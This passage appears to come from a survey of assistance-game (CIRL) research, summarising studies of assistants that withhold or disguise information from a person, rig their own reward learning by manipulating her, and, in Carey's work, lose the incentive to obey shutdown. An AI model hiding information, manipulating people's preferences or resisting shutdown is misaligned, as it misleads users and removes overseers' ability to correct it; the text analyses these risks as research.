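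Garber and colleagues also consider a person who draws no conclusion from the assistant's asking her. They think this is more realistic, citing experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two about each other. Giving her more information can still make the assistant defer to her less. It can also lower the pair's payoff, which never happens when both play optimally. The assistant may therefore do better if she knows less.

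If the person or the assistant could report everything they see, the other could decide alone, but limited communication can make the assistant defer less than no communication at all. These results cover a single decision in which asking has no penalty. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoff may omit things the person cares about, so acting without asking her could be worse than it appears.

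### Hiding information from a noisy chooser

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant with exactly the same goals as a person would ever restrict what she sees. They define interference as an action that gives her less information than another action with the same effects on everything else.

In one example, a programmer chooses between two settings for a command. One is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which setting is better. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and the other 0. If she chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she picks the better setting 98.2 per cent of the time, for an average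 of 3.93. If she reads the full page instead, she almost never errs when the better setting is worth 7, but she errs 27 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. Her average over the two cases is 3.86, so the assistant withholds the page.

Emmons and colleagues explain that the longer page is easier to misread, but the formula takes no account of length. The summary wins only because it replaces one close choice and one obvious choice with two fairly obvious ones. Other human models remove or reverse the advantage:

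| Human model | Average with the summary | Average with the full page |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| Errs 2 per cent of the time, whatever the stakes | 3.92 | 3.92 |

A designer who assumes a β of 1 for someone whose β is 0.5 builds an assistant that hides the manual from her, which leaves her worse off. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β there is some game in which the best assistant for a Boltzmann human must interfere with what the human observes, even if neither side has private information.

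Emmons and colleagues give two other reasons for interference, neither of which depends on human error. First, the assistant may know something it can't say. Suppose a person is choosing from ten versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with her system. It helps her by removing the incompatible ones from the list. If she knows that this is its policy, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Second, the assistant may want to learn her preferences. Suppose she strongly prefers one of two types of computer, but both machines available today are of the same type. The assistant can find out which type she wants by disguising one machine as the other type, then use the answer later. Neither reason applies if the person and the assistant can communicate freely and reliably. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this is always possible,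 since messages take time and either side may misunderstand them.

An experiment by Emmons and colleagues combines human error with private information. A simulated person chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1. She sees the first score of each product, and the assistant sees the second score of two of them. The assistant can hide up to four products, and she chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann formula. At β = 0.01 she chooses almost at random, and the assistant does best by hiding four, which amounts to choosing for her. This raises the average value of the chosen product from about 1.00 to 1.21. If she always took the highest score she saw, hiding four would lower the average from 1.33 to 1.21. At higher values of β, the assistant therefore has to weigh what she can infer from its choice of products to hide against the information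 she loses. When the assistant had no private scores, each extra hidden product reduced the payoff. Emmons and colleagues tested no real people, and they list other human models as future work.

### Changing the person who provides the evidence

If an assistant learns from a person's behaviour and can influence that behaviour, it can influence what it learns. Armstrong develops this objection in the blog post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. Suppose the assistant can begin with a manipulative move, such as propaganda, a drug or a trick. The person's policy as a whole is to pursue one reward from then on if the assistant makes that move, and a different one if it doesn't.

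The assistant could treat the manipulated branch as a distortion and the other branch as showing her real wishes. Armstrong replies that this again requires separating her planner from her reward, which can't be done from her behaviour alone. The problem would not arise for an assistant that could already recognise all its manipulative actions.

Alternatively, the assistant could attribute to her a single reward that depends on the whole history, under which she wants the first thing if nobody manipulates her and the second if somebody does. Armstrong concedes that such an assistant is "technically immune" to bias, because it only updates its beliefs about a fixed θ. But he points out that she has no such reward, and that the assistant still decides in practice which of the two she will pursue. It would choose the one it can satisfy more fully, and that comparison depends on the scales of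 the two rewards, which her behaviour doesn't reveal. He is also not confident that a preference for simple explanations would help. Someone forcibly injected with heroin might look like a simple maximiser of opioid effects, which is much easier to describe than the person she was before.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal account of the problem. In its example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and being a banker offers 10 points while being a doctor offers only 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its reward by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so lowers its score by a point under either reward. The paper calls such a learning process riggable. In one of its simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", so the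 agent avoided asking and pursued the banker's money.

Learning is uninfluenceable, in the paper's terms, if the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions can't change. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals which career is right.

### What a correctly specified game requires

An assistance game appears to discourage manipulation. Because the reward parameter θ never changes, manipulating the person can't improve the assistant's payoff by changing what counts as success. It usually does harm, because it makes the person's behaviour worse evidence about θ.

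For example, suppose the lunch counter's salads are mediocre. Salad is worth 1 to a woman who wants salad, cake is worth 3 to a woman who wants cake, and the wrong lunch is worth nothing. The assistant believes that she wants salad with probability 0.8. Normally she asks for what she wants nine times in ten. If the assistant shows her an advert for cake, she asks for cake nine times in ten whatever she wants. One assistant foresees this effect but still takes her requests as ordinary evidence, and the other allows for the advert when it interprets them:

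| | Expects without the advert | Expects with the advert | Earns with the advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes requests at face value | 1.26 | 1.97 | 0.62 |
| Allows for the advert | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first assistant shows the advert and the second doesn't. The first goes wrong because it uses one human model to predict her requests and another to interpret them. An assistant that follows Bayes' rule uses the same model for both, so it can't expect its own actions to shift its average belief in either direction.

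A consistent assistant can still be wrong about the advert. The human model has to specify how every action available to the assistant changes the person's behaviour under every candidate reward. An advert might create a craving she would rather not have, or remind her of a cake she loves. She asks for cake more often in both cases, but her requests are good evidence of what she values only in the second. Choosing between the two descriptions requires a normative assumption. A commenter on Armstrong's post adds that the standard game may be unable to represent manipulation. Both players see the whole state, so the state can't include the hidden condition of the person's mind. The model needs another variable that the assistant can affect but not observe.

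Armstrong and colleagues propose learning the reward the person would have stated if the assistant had never been switched on. The assistant then gains nothing by influencing what she actually says, but it needs a model of what she would have said. They also note that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance.

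Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programmer's error in the reward function can remove an assistant's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argues for systems whose obedience depends on fewer parts being correct, such as one small module that engineers have verified. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task, so that no estimate of the person's reliability could outweigh it. A driverless car built this way would obey an instruction to stop even from a toddler.
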